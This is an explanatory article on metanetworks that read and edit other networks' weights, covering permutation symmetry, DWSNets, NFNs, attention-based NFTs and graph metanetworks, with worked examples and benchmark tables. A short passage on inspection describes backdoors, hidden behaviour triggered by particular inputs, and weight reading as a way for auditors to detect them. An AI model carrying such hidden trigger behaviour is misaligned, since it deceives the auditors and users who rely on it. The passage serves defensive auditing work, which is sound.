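# Symmetry-Equivariant Metanetworks: Neural Networks That Read and Edit Other Networks' Weights

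## Why the same network can be written with many different weights

A metanetwork is a neural network that takes the weights of another trained neural network as its input. Some papers call it a neural functional or a weight-space network. A metanetwork may predict a property of the network it reads (the input network), such as its accuracy at classifying images or which data it was trained on. It may also output a changed set of weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes trained weights as a new kind of data, which public model repositories now hold in large quantities. This data is awkward to learn from because two files of weights can differ at almost every position and still hold the same network, in the sense that both give the same output for every possible input.

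### Two neurons change places

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, made up of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds another number called the *bias*, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between the input and the output are the *hidden layers*. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The *weight space* of an architecture is the set of all values its weights and biases could take, so a trained network is one point in that space.

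A network with one input x, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output has seven parameters: an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight for each hidden neuron, plus an output bias. Here are two settings of these parameters, both with an output bias of 1.

| | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, first neuron | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Setting A, second neuron | −1 | 4 | 5 |
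| Setting B, first neuron | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Setting B, second neuron | 2 | −1 | 3 |

For x = 2, the first neuron in setting A computes 2·2 − 1 = 3 and the second computes −1·2 + 4 = 2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 3·3 + 5·2 + 1 = 20. In setting B the first neuron computes 2 and the second computes 3, so the output is 5·2 + 3·3 + 1 = 20. Although the settings have different values at six of their seven positions, they give the same output for every input, because their calculations differ only in the order of two terms in a sum.

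The outgoing weights have to move with their neurons. If we swap only the incoming weights and biases and leave the outgoing weights at 3 and 5, the network computes a different function, and its output for x = 2 becomes 3·2 + 5·3 + 1 = 22.

A *neuron permutation* reorders the neurons of a hidden layer, moving their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights with them. Suppose the layer has incoming weights W₁, biases b₁, outgoing weights W₂ and activation function σ (ReLU here), and P is a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector. The permutation replaces W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each neuron in the same way, σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = Pσ(W₁x + b₁), and the Pᵀ in the next layer cancels the P, so the network's output is unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives this argument for any hidden layer of a deeper network.

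Other changes to the weights also leave the network's function unchanged. These include rescaling a neuron, flipping its signs and, in the attention heads of language models, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two projections. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these changes.

### How many copies there are

A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so two neurons have 2 orderings and ten have 3,628,800. Each layer's order can change independently, so the counts multiply across layers. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at 10^3498 for an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Their upper estimate for atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.

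Later papers, including *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023), credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen. He described it in "On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces", a chapter of *Advanced Neural Computers* (ed. Eckmiller, 1990). He also asked whether the known symmetries were the only ones. According to *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), Sussmann answered this question for networks with a single hidden layer and tanh activation. If no neuron is redundant, the function such a network computes determines its weights, except for the order and signs of the neurons.

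These equivalent settings are a problem for a metanetwork because training doesn't always put the neurons in the same order. Training usually starts from random weights, and the random seed determines which of the equivalent settings a run ends up in. To test how much neuron order matters in practice, Ainsworth and colleagues took two independently trained networks and reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two in weight space. For two ResNets trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it never rose above the average error of the two endpoints. Without matching, networks along the line can compute a different function even when both endpoints compute the same one. For example, halfway between settings A and B, both hidden neurons have an incoming weight of 0.5, a bias of 1.5 and an outgoing weight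 of 4. For x = 0 that network outputs 13, while A and B both output 21.

The result does not hold for every pair of networks. The same paper constructs weight settings that no reordering can align, though ordinary training does not seem to reach settings of this kind.

### Invariant and equivariant readers

The right response to a reordered copy depends on what the metanetwork outputs. In some tasks, it predicts a single property of the whole network, such as its accuracy or the dataset it was trained on. That prediction should be the same for settings A and B. A map F is *invariant* to a symmetry g if F(g·θ) = F(θ) for every setting of the weights θ.

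Other tasks require one value per weight. An editor might output a correction to add to each weight, and a pruning tool might mark each weight as one to keep or drop. For these tasks, identical outputs for settings A and B would be a mistake. Suppose an editor, given setting A, adds 0.5 to the first neuron's outgoing weight. The network's output for x = 2 goes from 20 to 21.5. Given setting B, the editor must add 0.5 to the *second* neuron's outgoing weight, because the same weight is now there. If it changes the first neuron's again, the network outputs 21 instead of 21.5. A map F is *equivariant* if F(g·θ) = g·F(θ), meaning that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

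In *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) divide their experiments into tasks that require invariance, such as predicting a classifier's accuracy, and tasks that require equivariance, such as editing the content a network encodes.

### The 2020 studies

Machine learning on collections of trained networks took shape in 2020 with two studies whose methods had neither property built in. Both studies used small convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them.

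Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 CNNs with randomly drawn settings and saved each one at 20 points during training. They then put all of a network's weights into one long list and trained a second network to predict the settings from it, including the image dataset, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the activation function and the method used to set the starting weights. On networks of a single architecture, with 92,868 weights each, the second network predicted every setting they tried with fairly high accuracy, except for the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). Even 5,000 consecutive weights, around 5% of a typical network, revealed a good deal about the settings, and the training data left a stronger mark on the convolutional layers than on the later ones. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledged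 that their list did not account for permutations and left that to future work.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues tried to predict a network's accuracy without running it. They built a *model zoo*, a population of trained networks used as a dataset. Their Small CNN Zoo holds about 120,000 networks of 4,970 weights each, trained on four image datasets. They gave a standard regression method (boosted decision trees) either the raw weights or 56 summary statistics: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of four layers. The summary statistics gave better predictions on all four datasets. On greyscale CIFAR-10 they reached an R² of 0.984, against 0.970 for the raw weights, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

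Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their methods could not learn to compute percentiles from raw weights, and that 56 numbers take fewer examples to learn from than 4,970. Another possible explanation is symmetry. Reordering neurons moves the entries of a layer's weight matrix without changing their values, so the mean, variance and percentiles stay the same, even though they weren't chosen for this property. But these statistics lose too much information, because they don't record which neuron connects to which. In the two-neuron example, the incorrect swap that output 22 has the same per-layer statistics as setting A.

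Unterthiner and colleagues used *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings, to test whether a predictor carries over to networks trained on other data. Tau is the share of network pairs that the predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so it runs from −1 to 1, with random ranking near 0. Without ties, a tau of 0.60 means that the predictor ranks 80% of pairs correctly. Predictors trained on one dataset's networks and tested on another's scored between 0.60 and 0.80. On 216 much larger ResNets, tau fell to between 0.28 and 0.59 when predictions were compared with test accuracy. It was slightly higher when they were compared with training accuracy, so the predictor may have picked up how well a network fits its own training examples.

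The per-layer summary is still used as a baseline, which Zhou and colleagues named StatNN, and it is hard to beat by much. On networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, their symmetry-aware metanetwork reached a tau of 0.934, compared with 0.915 for StatNN. The gap was wider on networks trained on photographs of house numbers, where the metanetwork reached 0.931 and StatNN 0.843. On those networks, the metanetwork ordered about 3.5% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 8% for StatNN.

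Security researchers had dealt with neuron order before either study, in attacks that infer facts about a model's training data from its weights. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a paper about these attacks, describes a 2018 classifier by Ganju and colleagues that processes each layer's neurons as an unordered set. This change made the attack considerably more successful.

### What ignoring the order costs

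A plain network that reads a flat list of weights ties its own parameters to positions in the list. The parameters for position 17 are useful only if that position holds comparable numbers across input networks, but reordering an input network's neurons puts a different neuron's weight there. Nothing in the reading network's design makes it give the same answer for every ordering, so it has to learn to do so from examples. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) points out that this uses data and capacity to learn a fact that was known beforehand.

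Navon and colleagues tested how well different metanetworks handle this symmetry using *implicit neural representations* (INRs). An INR is a small network trained to encode a single image or shape by mapping a point's coordinates to the value there, such as a pixel's brightness, so the image is stored in the weights. They trained one INR for each handwritten digit in the MNIST collection, each from its own random start, and then trained several metanetworks to identify the digit from the weights. Random guessing is right about 10% of the time, and a plain MLP reached 17.55%. Adding randomly reordered copies to the MLP's training data raised its accuracy only to 29.26%. A single layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Reordering every network to match a common reference before classifying it raised the MLP's accuracy to 58.98%.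 In practice this match is approximate, because finding the best one is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, as Ainsworth and colleagues proved. A metanetwork with the permutation symmetry built into its layers reached 85.71%.

The comparison is fair in that all of these readers had the same data and training procedure, but their architectures differ in more than symmetry. Separately trained INRs of the same picture also vary in other ways besides neuron order. On the harder Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, the symmetric reader improved from 67.06% to 75.12% when Navon and colleagues gave it ten separately trained INRs of each picture instead of one. The extra nine would not have helped if they had only been reorderings of the first. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also reports that readers without suitable built-in structure typically need larger training sets and still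 tend to do worse.

### Reading weights as a form of inspection

Digits stored as INRs are a test bed. Metanetworks would matter more if applied to networks that people rely on. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, and auditors check whether a network is what its supplier says it is. Wolanowsky and colleagues list auditing questions for openly released language models: what data the model was trained on, and whether and where someone has altered it since. Running a model on test inputs can answer some of this, but it may miss behaviour that those inputs don't bring out, a weakness that *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes in methods that read networks through probes. The clearest case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never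 find it by trying inputs, but can still read the weights.

For yes-or-no questions like that one, the usual measure is *AUROC*, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (a network with a backdoor) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Getting a high AUROC on a model zoo is easier than doing a useful audit. In a zoo, somebody has trained thousands of similar networks and knows the right answer for each, while an auditor typically has one network, probably larger, from a source that may have reasons to hide something. Whether a trained weight reader could do part of an interpreter's or an auditor's work depends on how accurate it remains under those conditions.

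## Equivariant layers for multilayer perceptrons: DWSNets and neural functional networks

In 2023 two groups published metanetworks that treat all orderings of an MLP's neurons alike by design. Navon and colleagues called theirs Deep Weight-Space Networks (DWSNets), and Zhou and colleagues called theirs neural functional networks (NFNs). The hard part was finding every linear map on weight space that is equivariant to neuron permutations. Both groups did this and used the maps as layers, with a simple function such as ReLU between them. ReLU acts on each number separately, so applying it before or after a reordering gives the same result, and a stack of these layers is therefore also equivariant.

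### The symmetry group

Take an MLP with M weight matrices, d₀ inputs, d_M outputs, and hidden layers of d₁, d₂, …, d_{M−1} neurons. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix Wₘ is the weight from neuron j of layer m−1 to neuron i of layer m. Each hidden layer can take any order independently of the others, so the symmetry group is

G = S(d₁) × S(d₂) × … × S(d_{M−1}),

where S(n) is the set of all n! orderings of n things. An element of G picks one permutation matrix Pₘ for each hidden layer and changes the weights and biases as follows:

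Wₘ → Pₘ Wₘ Pₘ₋₁ᵀ and bₘ → Pₘ bₘ.

The inputs and outputs keep their order, so P₀ and P_M are identity matrices. Navon and colleagues object that inr2vec, an earlier model that reads weights, assumes the wrong symmetry group. It treats the rows of all the weight matrices as one unordered set, although most reorderings of those rows change what the input network computes.

### A layer with four learned numbers

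The simplest case is a single matrix X whose rows and columns can be reordered independently, like the weight matrix between two hidden layers. A general linear layer computes each output entry as a weighted sum of all the input entries, so it has one coefficient for each pair of output position (i, j) and input position (k, l).

For the layer to be equivariant, this coefficient has to stay the same when a reordering moves both positions together. Since a reordering can carry any row to any other row, the coefficient can't depend on which rows and columns are involved. It can depend only on whether the two positions share a row and whether they share a column, because no reordering changes either fact. This leaves four cases, and so four coefficients: one for the entry itself, one for the rest of its row, one for the rest of its column and one for everything else. Regrouping the sums gives

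Yᵢⱼ = a·Xᵢⱼ + b·(mean of row i) + c·(mean of column j) + d·(mean of all entries).

Navon and colleagues take this layer from 2018 work by Hartford and colleagues. They write it with sums instead of means, which only rescales b, c and d.

Let X have the rows (1, 3) and (5, 11), and let a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 1. The row means are 2 and 8, the column means are 3 and 7, and the overall mean is 5. The top left output is 2·1 − 2 + 3·3 + 5 = 14. The other entries follow in the same way:

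| | Input rows | Output rows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) and (5, 11) | (14, 30) and (16, 40) |
| Rows swapped | (5, 11) and (1, 3) | (16, 40) and (14, 30) |
| Columns swapped | (3, 1) and (11, 5) | (30, 14) and (40, 16) |

Swapping rows of the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then swapping the same rows of the output. The same is true of columns. This holds for any choice of a, b, c and d, so training can set them freely. On a 32 × 32 matrix, this layer has four coefficients, compared with 1,048,576 for a general linear layer.

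In practice each position holds several numbers, called channels, and each of the four coefficients becomes a small matrix that mixes them.

### The full DWSNets layer

Applying the four-number layer to each matrix separately would ignore how the matrices connect. Row i of one matrix and column i of the next belong to the same neuron, and an equivariant layer can use this connection.

An MLP's parameters come in 2M pieces, M weight matrices and M biases. A linear map on the whole weight space therefore splits into (2M)² blocks, one from each piece to each piece. Navon and colleagues proved that each block can be solved separately, and that the solutions together give every linear equivariant map. For a matrix Wₘ well inside the network, and leaving out biases, the new value is a sum of four terms:

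F(W)ₘ = self(Wₘ) + adjacent(Wₘ₋₁, Wₘ₊₁) + sum(the other inner matrices) + boundary(W₁, W_M).

| Term | What it adds to entry (i, j) of Wₘ | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The entry, its row sum, its column sum and the total | 4 |
| Adjacent, from Wₘ₋₁ | The sum of the weights entering neuron j, and the matrix total | 2 |
| Adjacent, from Wₘ₊₁ | The sum of the weights leaving neuron i, and the matrix total | 2 |
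| Sum | The total of each other inner matrix | 1 per matrix |
| Boundary | Totals of W₁ and W_M, with a separate coefficient for each network input and output | d₀ + d_M |

The boundary term has more coefficients because inputs and outputs have a fixed order. A layer may therefore treat the first pixel of an image differently from the second.

The adjacent terms capture which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron, information that the per-layer statistics of 2020 left out. In the two-neuron example, setting A had incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. A layer that adds each neuron's incoming weight to its outgoing weight gives 5 and 4 for A, and 4 and 5 for the reordered setting B. For the incorrect swap, which moved only the incoming weights, it gives 2 and 7. Each pair adds up to 9, but if a nonlinear function such as squaring is applied before summing,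 A and B both give 41 and the incorrect swap gives 53.

Navon and colleagues used digit INRs with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 1 output, which gives 1,185 parameters. A general linear layer on that weight space has about 1.4 million coefficients for each pair of channels, while the equivariant layer has 75, the sum of the paper's counts for all the blocks.

Some of these blocks matter much more than others. On the digit INRs, a version that kept only the blocks linking pieces that share a hidden layer scored 85.68%, compared with 85.71% for the full layer. A version that read only the biases scored 65.87%, which is higher than the plain MLP scored with every network aligned beforehand.

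Navon and colleagues proved that a DWSNet, despite its heavily restricted layers, can approximate running the input network. It places a copy of an input x alongside W₁ as a second channel, multiplies the two channels entry by entry, sums each row to get W₁x, adds the bias, applies ReLU and copies the result alongside W₂. Repeating this carries x through the whole network. It follows, under some conditions, that a DWSNet can approximate any smoothly varying property of the function an MLP computes. These existence results don't guarantee that training will find such a solution. A 2026 proof showed that the main permutation-equivariant designs are equally expressive.

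### What if inputs and outputs could move too?

Zhou and colleagues point out that the NFN layer is mathematically equivalent to the DWSNets layer when only hidden neurons can be reordered. They also proposed a second version that assumes the inputs and outputs can be reordered too. The first and last weight matrices then follow the same rules as the rest, and the number of coefficients depends only on the number of layers.

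This can greatly reduce the number of coefficients. For a classifier of small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs, the hidden-only layer needs about 19 million coefficients just to map the first weight matrix to itself. Navon and colleagues avoided this by first compressing the inputs to 16 with an ordinary linear map.

But the assumption behind the second version is false. Swapping the two coordinates of an image INR reflects the picture across its diagonal, and swapping a classifier's outputs relabels its classes. Zhou and colleagues address this with position encodings, fixed or learned codes attached to each column of the first matrix and to each row of the last matrix and bias. The codes stay in place when the inputs or outputs move, so a network with swapped inputs no longer looks like a reordered copy of the original.

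Zhou and colleagues also extended both versions to simple CNNs. In a CNN, only the channels can be reordered, and each weight is a small filter. They treat the numbers inside a filter as extra channels of a single entry.

### Attention between rows and columns

DWSNets and NFNs pool by summing or averaging, which counts every entry in a row equally. Navon and colleagues used the maximum in their experiments, which keeps the layer equivariant but makes it nonlinear. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) replaces the sums with attention, the operation at the core of language models. Attention compares each item with the others and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count for more.

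Plain attention among all the weights would be equivariant to every shuffle, including those that change the network's function. It would also need a lot of compute, which grows with the square of the number of weights. The layer in *Neural Functional Transformers* (NFTs) instead compares the rows of one matrix with the columns of the matrix before it. Both have one entry for each neuron in the layer between the two matrices. A comparison multiplies matching entries, so the result stays the same only if the entries of the rows and columns are reordered together, as in a neuron permutation. The paper proves that the NFT layer, with a learned code added for each network layer, is equivariant to neuron permutations and to no other shuffles.

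The drawback is that computation grows with the cube of the input network's width, and the paper reports that large NFTs are hard to train stably.

The same paper uses NFTs in a method called INR2Array. An encoder takes an INR's weights and outputs an array of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A decoder turns each vector into the weights of a new INR, which should reproduce that patch. Training needs no labels, because the original INR provides the target output. Afterwards the encoder stays fixed, and a separate classifier learns to recognise the picture from the array.

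### Scores on picture classification

Zhou and colleagues built their own collection of INRs, with 45,000 training images per dataset. They trained 10 INRs for each training image from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 20 for each from CIFAR-10, all from separate random starts. *Neural Functional Transformers* followed the same procedure, so these 2023 test accuracies are roughly comparable:

| Reader | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
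|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 14.5% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| MLP with reordered copies | 21.0% | 15.9% | 18.9% |
| DWSNets | 74.4% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| NFN, hidden neurons only | 92.5% | 72.7% | 44.1% |
| NFN, all neurons with position encodings | 92.9% | 75.6% | 46.6% |
| INR2Array with NFN encoder | 94.6% | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| INR2Array with NFT encoder | 98.5% | 79.3% | 63.4% |

DWSNets and the hidden-only NFN have equivalent layers, so the 18-point gap between them on MNIST must come from something other than symmetry, such as network width, pooling or the training procedure. DWSNets had also scored 11 points higher on the INRs of Navon and colleagues than on these, so comparing scores from two papers can mislead unless both used the same collection of networks.

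On CIFAR-10, the NFN with the false assumption and the repair beat the hidden-only version while using 35% as many parameters. Attention made the largest difference, since INR2Array with an NFN encoder did no better than a plain NFN. But Zhou and colleagues note that no weight reader at the time performed nearly as well as ordinary image classifiers, which have the geometry of images built in. Navon and colleagues had also found their CIFAR-10 results unsatisfactory. They suspected that an INR's behaviour outside the image borders, which training did not constrain, added noise to the weights.

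### Adapting, ranking and pruning networks

Navon and colleagues also tested whether a metanetwork could adapt a classifier to new conditions. They trained 5,000 small MLPs, each to tell apart two randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, and used 4,000 of them to train the metanetwork. It read a classifier's weights and output a correction to subtract from them, so that the classifier would work on rotated, flipped, noisy and discoloured photographs. The classifiers were right on 60.92% of these photographs without correction and 71.36% with the DWSNet's correction, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used new classifiers as well as new photographs, and each correction took a single pass through the metanetwork.

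The hidden-only NFN's clearest lead over StatNN in ranking CNNs by accuracy was on the house-number networks. The all-neuron NFN lost most of that lead, with a tau of 0.856, only 0.013 above StatNN's. NFTs, which also start from the all-neuron assumption, scored 0.858. Position encodings evidently don't always make up for assuming too much symmetry.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on MLPs trained on MNIST, using 20,000 saved networks from 2,000 training runs for each of two depths. The hidden-only NFN had a tau of 0.876 on three-layer networks and 0.871 on five-layer ones, compared with 0.854 and 0.860 for StatNN. On the three-layer networks, the NFN misordered about 6% of pairs and StatNN about 7%.

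According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, an untrained network contains a "winning ticket", a sparse subnetwork that can train to the same performance as the whole. The usual way to find one is to train the full network, remove the smallest weights and return the rest to their starting values. In their pruning experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried to skip this training by having an NFN predict from the starting weights which 5% to keep. For each of two kinds of network, they had 400 examples for training the NFN and 50 for testing it.

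| Weights kept | CNN on CIFAR-10 | MLP on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.1% | 97.8% |
| 5%, chosen after training | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| 5%, predicted by all-neuron NFN | 41.4% | 94.8% |
| 5%, predicted from each weight alone | 42.6% | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 21.1% | 89.6% |

The predicted masks come close to the ones found by training. But a stripped-down NFN that processes each weight alone, without information from its row, column or other layers, did slightly better than the full one. When Zhou and colleagues plotted what a version of this simple predictor had learned for the MLPs, it was close to the familiar rule of keeping the weights that start out large. The task doesn't seem to need information about how neurons connect, so success at it is weak evidence that NFNs use such information. INR editing is a better test, because the stripped-down version did much worse there.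 Navon and colleagues had tried a different pruning task with DWSNets and failed because the metanetwork tended to strip some layers and leave others untouched.

### Reordered copies and alignment

On the digit INRs, DWSNets easily beat the two obvious alternatives, training a plain MLP on reordered copies and aligning all the networks first. Navon and colleagues also compared the methods on other tasks. The sine-wave column below gives the error in recovering a wave's height and frequency from the weights of an INR that encodes it, so lower is better.

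| Reader | Fashion-MNIST INRs | Sine waves (error) | Adapting classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 19.91% | 7.39 | 64.33% |
| MLP with reordered copies | 22.76% | 5.65 | 64.69% |
| MLP after alignment | 47.79% | 4.47 | 67.66% |
| DWSNets | 67.06% | 1.39 | 71.36% |

Reordered copies helped a little on every task. Zhou and colleagues also tried larger MLPs, with about as many parameters as their NFNs, in case the first ones were too small to benefit. On the MNIST INRs, an MLP with 8,000 units per layer classified 77.8% of its training examples and 15.8% of the test examples correctly. When trained with reordered copies, it scored 20.3% and 21.3%. The copies stopped the MLP from memorising its training set, but it did not learn the symmetry instead.

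Other kinds of augmentation do help, even with a metanetwork that has the symmetry built in. Navon and colleagues altered INR weights to rotate, shift or rescale the encoded picture, added noise, and randomly dropped weights. This raised DWSNets from 77.20% to 80.20% on the digits. Adding batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling values during training, brought the score to 85.71%.

Alignment was a stronger baseline, and it recovered over half of the DWSNet's gain on adapting classifiers, but it was slow to compute. Navon and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' method for aligning many networks at once, and on the MNIST INRs it had not finished one iteration after 24 hours at its default precision. They therefore used a much looser precision, aligned a sample of 1,000 networks, and matched all the others to the average of those. These results probably understate how well alignment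 could perform with more computation.

Starting every network from the same initial weights can also avoid most of the problem, because neurons then tend to keep comparable positions. The original inr2vec method relied on this. When Zhou and colleagues tested inr2vec on independently initialised INRs of 3D shapes, it classified 39.1% correctly, against 88.7% for an NFN. An auditor can't control how someone else's network was initialised, so a method that depends on shared initial weights would be of little use for audits.

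### Deriving the layers automatically

DWSNets and NFNs require working out the blocks by hand for each type of architecture, and the original versions covered only MLPs and simple CNNs. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) gave an algorithm that derives the blocks for any architecture, given a list of its weight arrays and which of their dimensions reorder together.

To build a map from one matrix to another, the algorithm takes the row and column indices of the output and input. It lists every way of dividing these four indices into groups whose members all reorder together. Each division gives one basic map, which sets the indices within a group equal and sums over any group that contains only input indices. A matrix whose rows and columns reorder separately has four valid divisions, which give the entry, its row sum, its column sum and the total, as in the four-number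 layer.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, show why the automation is useful. Their recurrent weights connect a layer to itself, so reordering the layer's neurons reorders the rows and columns of the weight matrix in the same way. The same reordering therefore applies to all four indices, and all 15 ways of dividing them into groups are valid. One of the extra maps extracts the diagonal, which holds each neuron's connection to itself.

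Zhou, Finn and Harrison trained 10,000 recurrent networks to complete sums such as "15+20=" and predicted each one's success rate from its weights. Their metanetwork reached a tau of 0.897, compared with 0.884 for StatNN, another small improvement on a strong baseline. They also used these layers in learned optimisers, which are networks trained to choose another network's weight updates. Across an MLP, a CNN, a recurrent language model and a small transformer, their version usually reached the lowest training loss, but they trained a separate optimiser for each task and did not test whether an optimiser trained on one task would work on another. On the CNN, their version did better than an NFN even though it wrongly assumes that the positions inside a filter can be reordered. They suggest that having fewer parameters made it easier to train.

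The number of basic maps grows quickly for arrays with more dimensions, and Zhou, Finn and Harrison had not shown that a single metanetwork of this kind could process a mix of architectures. The algorithm removes the need to derive layers by hand, but each layer it produces still fits only one architecture. Later researchers tried to overcome this limitation more than to improve the accuracy scores. INR2Array had already outperformed DWSNets and NFNs on INR classification by the end of 2023. To process varied architectures, researchers turned to graph-based designs, which Lim and colleagues and Kofinas and colleagues were developing at about the same time. Wolanowsky and colleagues applied these designs to language models in 2026.

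## Networks treated as graphs: graph metanetworks

A DWSNet or an NFN has separate coefficients for each weight matrix of the input network, so it cannot read a network with an extra layer. Graph metanetworks (GMNs) instead turn the input network into a graph and process it with a graph neural network, which learns one small rule and applies it at every neuron. The workshop paper *Neural Networks Are Graphs!* (Zhang, Kofinas and Zhang, 2023) proposed this approach. Two fuller versions followed: *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) and *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024).

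### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes could be atoms and the edges chemical bonds. Each node and each edge has a list of numbers attached to it, its *features*. A graph neural network (GNN) updates these features in rounds of *message passing*. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and computes its new features from the sum and its old features:

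vᵢ ← U(vᵢ, Σⱼ M(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)).

Here vᵢ is the features of node i, and eᵢⱼ is the features of the edge from node j to node i. M computes the messages and U the update, and both are usually small MLPs. Many GNNs update only the nodes, but a metanetwork also needs to update the edges, which hold the weights, so it adds a second rule, eᵢⱼ ← E(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ). After one round a node's features depend on its neighbours, and after two rounds on its neighbours' neighbours as well.

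M, U and E contain nearly all the learned numbers. Every node and edge uses the same three functions, which lets a GNN process graphs of any size and shape and also makes it equivariant. Renumbering the nodes changes the order in which a node adds up its messages, but not their total, so every node ends up with the same features under its new number. *Machine learning and invariant theory* (2022) writes this as f(ΠAΠᵀ, ΠX) = Πf(A, X), where X holds the node features, A records the edges and Π is any reordering of the nodes. Navon and colleagues had to work out every block of an equivariant layer to get this property, whereas in a GNN it follows from summing the messages. However, message passing cannot express every equivariant function of a graph.

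### The two-neuron network as a graph

The parameter graph of the two-neuron example has four nodes: the input x, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and the output y. In Kofinas and colleagues' version, each weight is the feature of an edge and each bias is the feature of its neuron's node. The input has no bias, so its node's feature starts at 0.

Suppose a message is the sender's feature multiplied by the weight on the edge. The receiving node adds its messages to its own feature and applies ReLU. In setting A, h₁ becomes ReLU(−1 + 2·0) = 0, h₂ becomes ReLU(4 − 1·0) = 4, and y becomes ReLU(1 + 3·(−1) + 5·4) = 18. All nodes update at once, so y receives the old features of h₁ and h₂. Each edge then adds the new features of the nodes at its two ends to its own feature.

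| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node h₁ | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Node h₂ | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Node y | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Edge x → h₁ | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Edge x → h₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge h₁ → y | 3 | 21 | 5 | 27 |
| Edge h₂ → y | 5 | 27 | 3 | 21 |

The results for B are those for A with the two hidden neurons exchanged. The incorrect swap does not move the outgoing weights, so it gives y = 1 + 3·4 + 5·(−1) = 8 instead of 18. One round is therefore enough to distinguish it from a real reordering.

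In a working GMN, training determines the rules, and each feature is a list of perhaps 64 numbers. To edit a network, the GMN outputs the final features of each edge. To predict a property of the whole network, Lim and colleagues average the final features of all the edges, while Kofinas and colleagues usually combine the final features of the output nodes.

### Convolutions, normalisation and residual connections

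For an MLP, the parameter graph is the same as the *computation graph*, which has a node for every number the network computes. For a CNN, the computation graph is much larger because a filter uses the same few weights at every position of the image. A 2 × 2 filter has four weights, but on a 32 × 32 image it helps to compute about 1,000 values, each with its own edges. The computation graph also works for only one image size. Lim and colleagues therefore gave the parameter graph one node per channel and put each weight on exactly one edge.

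The two papers handle most components differently:

| Component | Lim and colleagues | Kofinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | An edge from an extra node, one per layer | A feature of the neuron's node |
| Convolution filter | Parallel edges, one per weight, each labelled with its position in the filter | One edge with the whole filter as a list |
| Normalisation layer | Two extra nodes with edges to every neuron in the layer | A second row of nodes, joined one to one with the first |
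| Residual connection | Edges with the fixed value 1 | Edges with the value 1 |

Lim and colleagues chose bias nodes because these nodes let all the biases in a layer influence one another in a single round, as in the layers of Navon and colleagues. Kofinas and colleagues pad small filters with zeros up to the largest size in the collection, so a 3 × 3 filter among 5 × 5 ones becomes a list of 25 numbers, including 16 added zeros.

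A normalisation layer rescales the values passing through the network, then multiplies each by a learned number and adds another. Kofinas and colleagues treat the multiplication and addition as a linear layer in which each neuron connects only to its counterpart in the next layer. The multiplier goes on the edge between them, and the added number goes on the new node.

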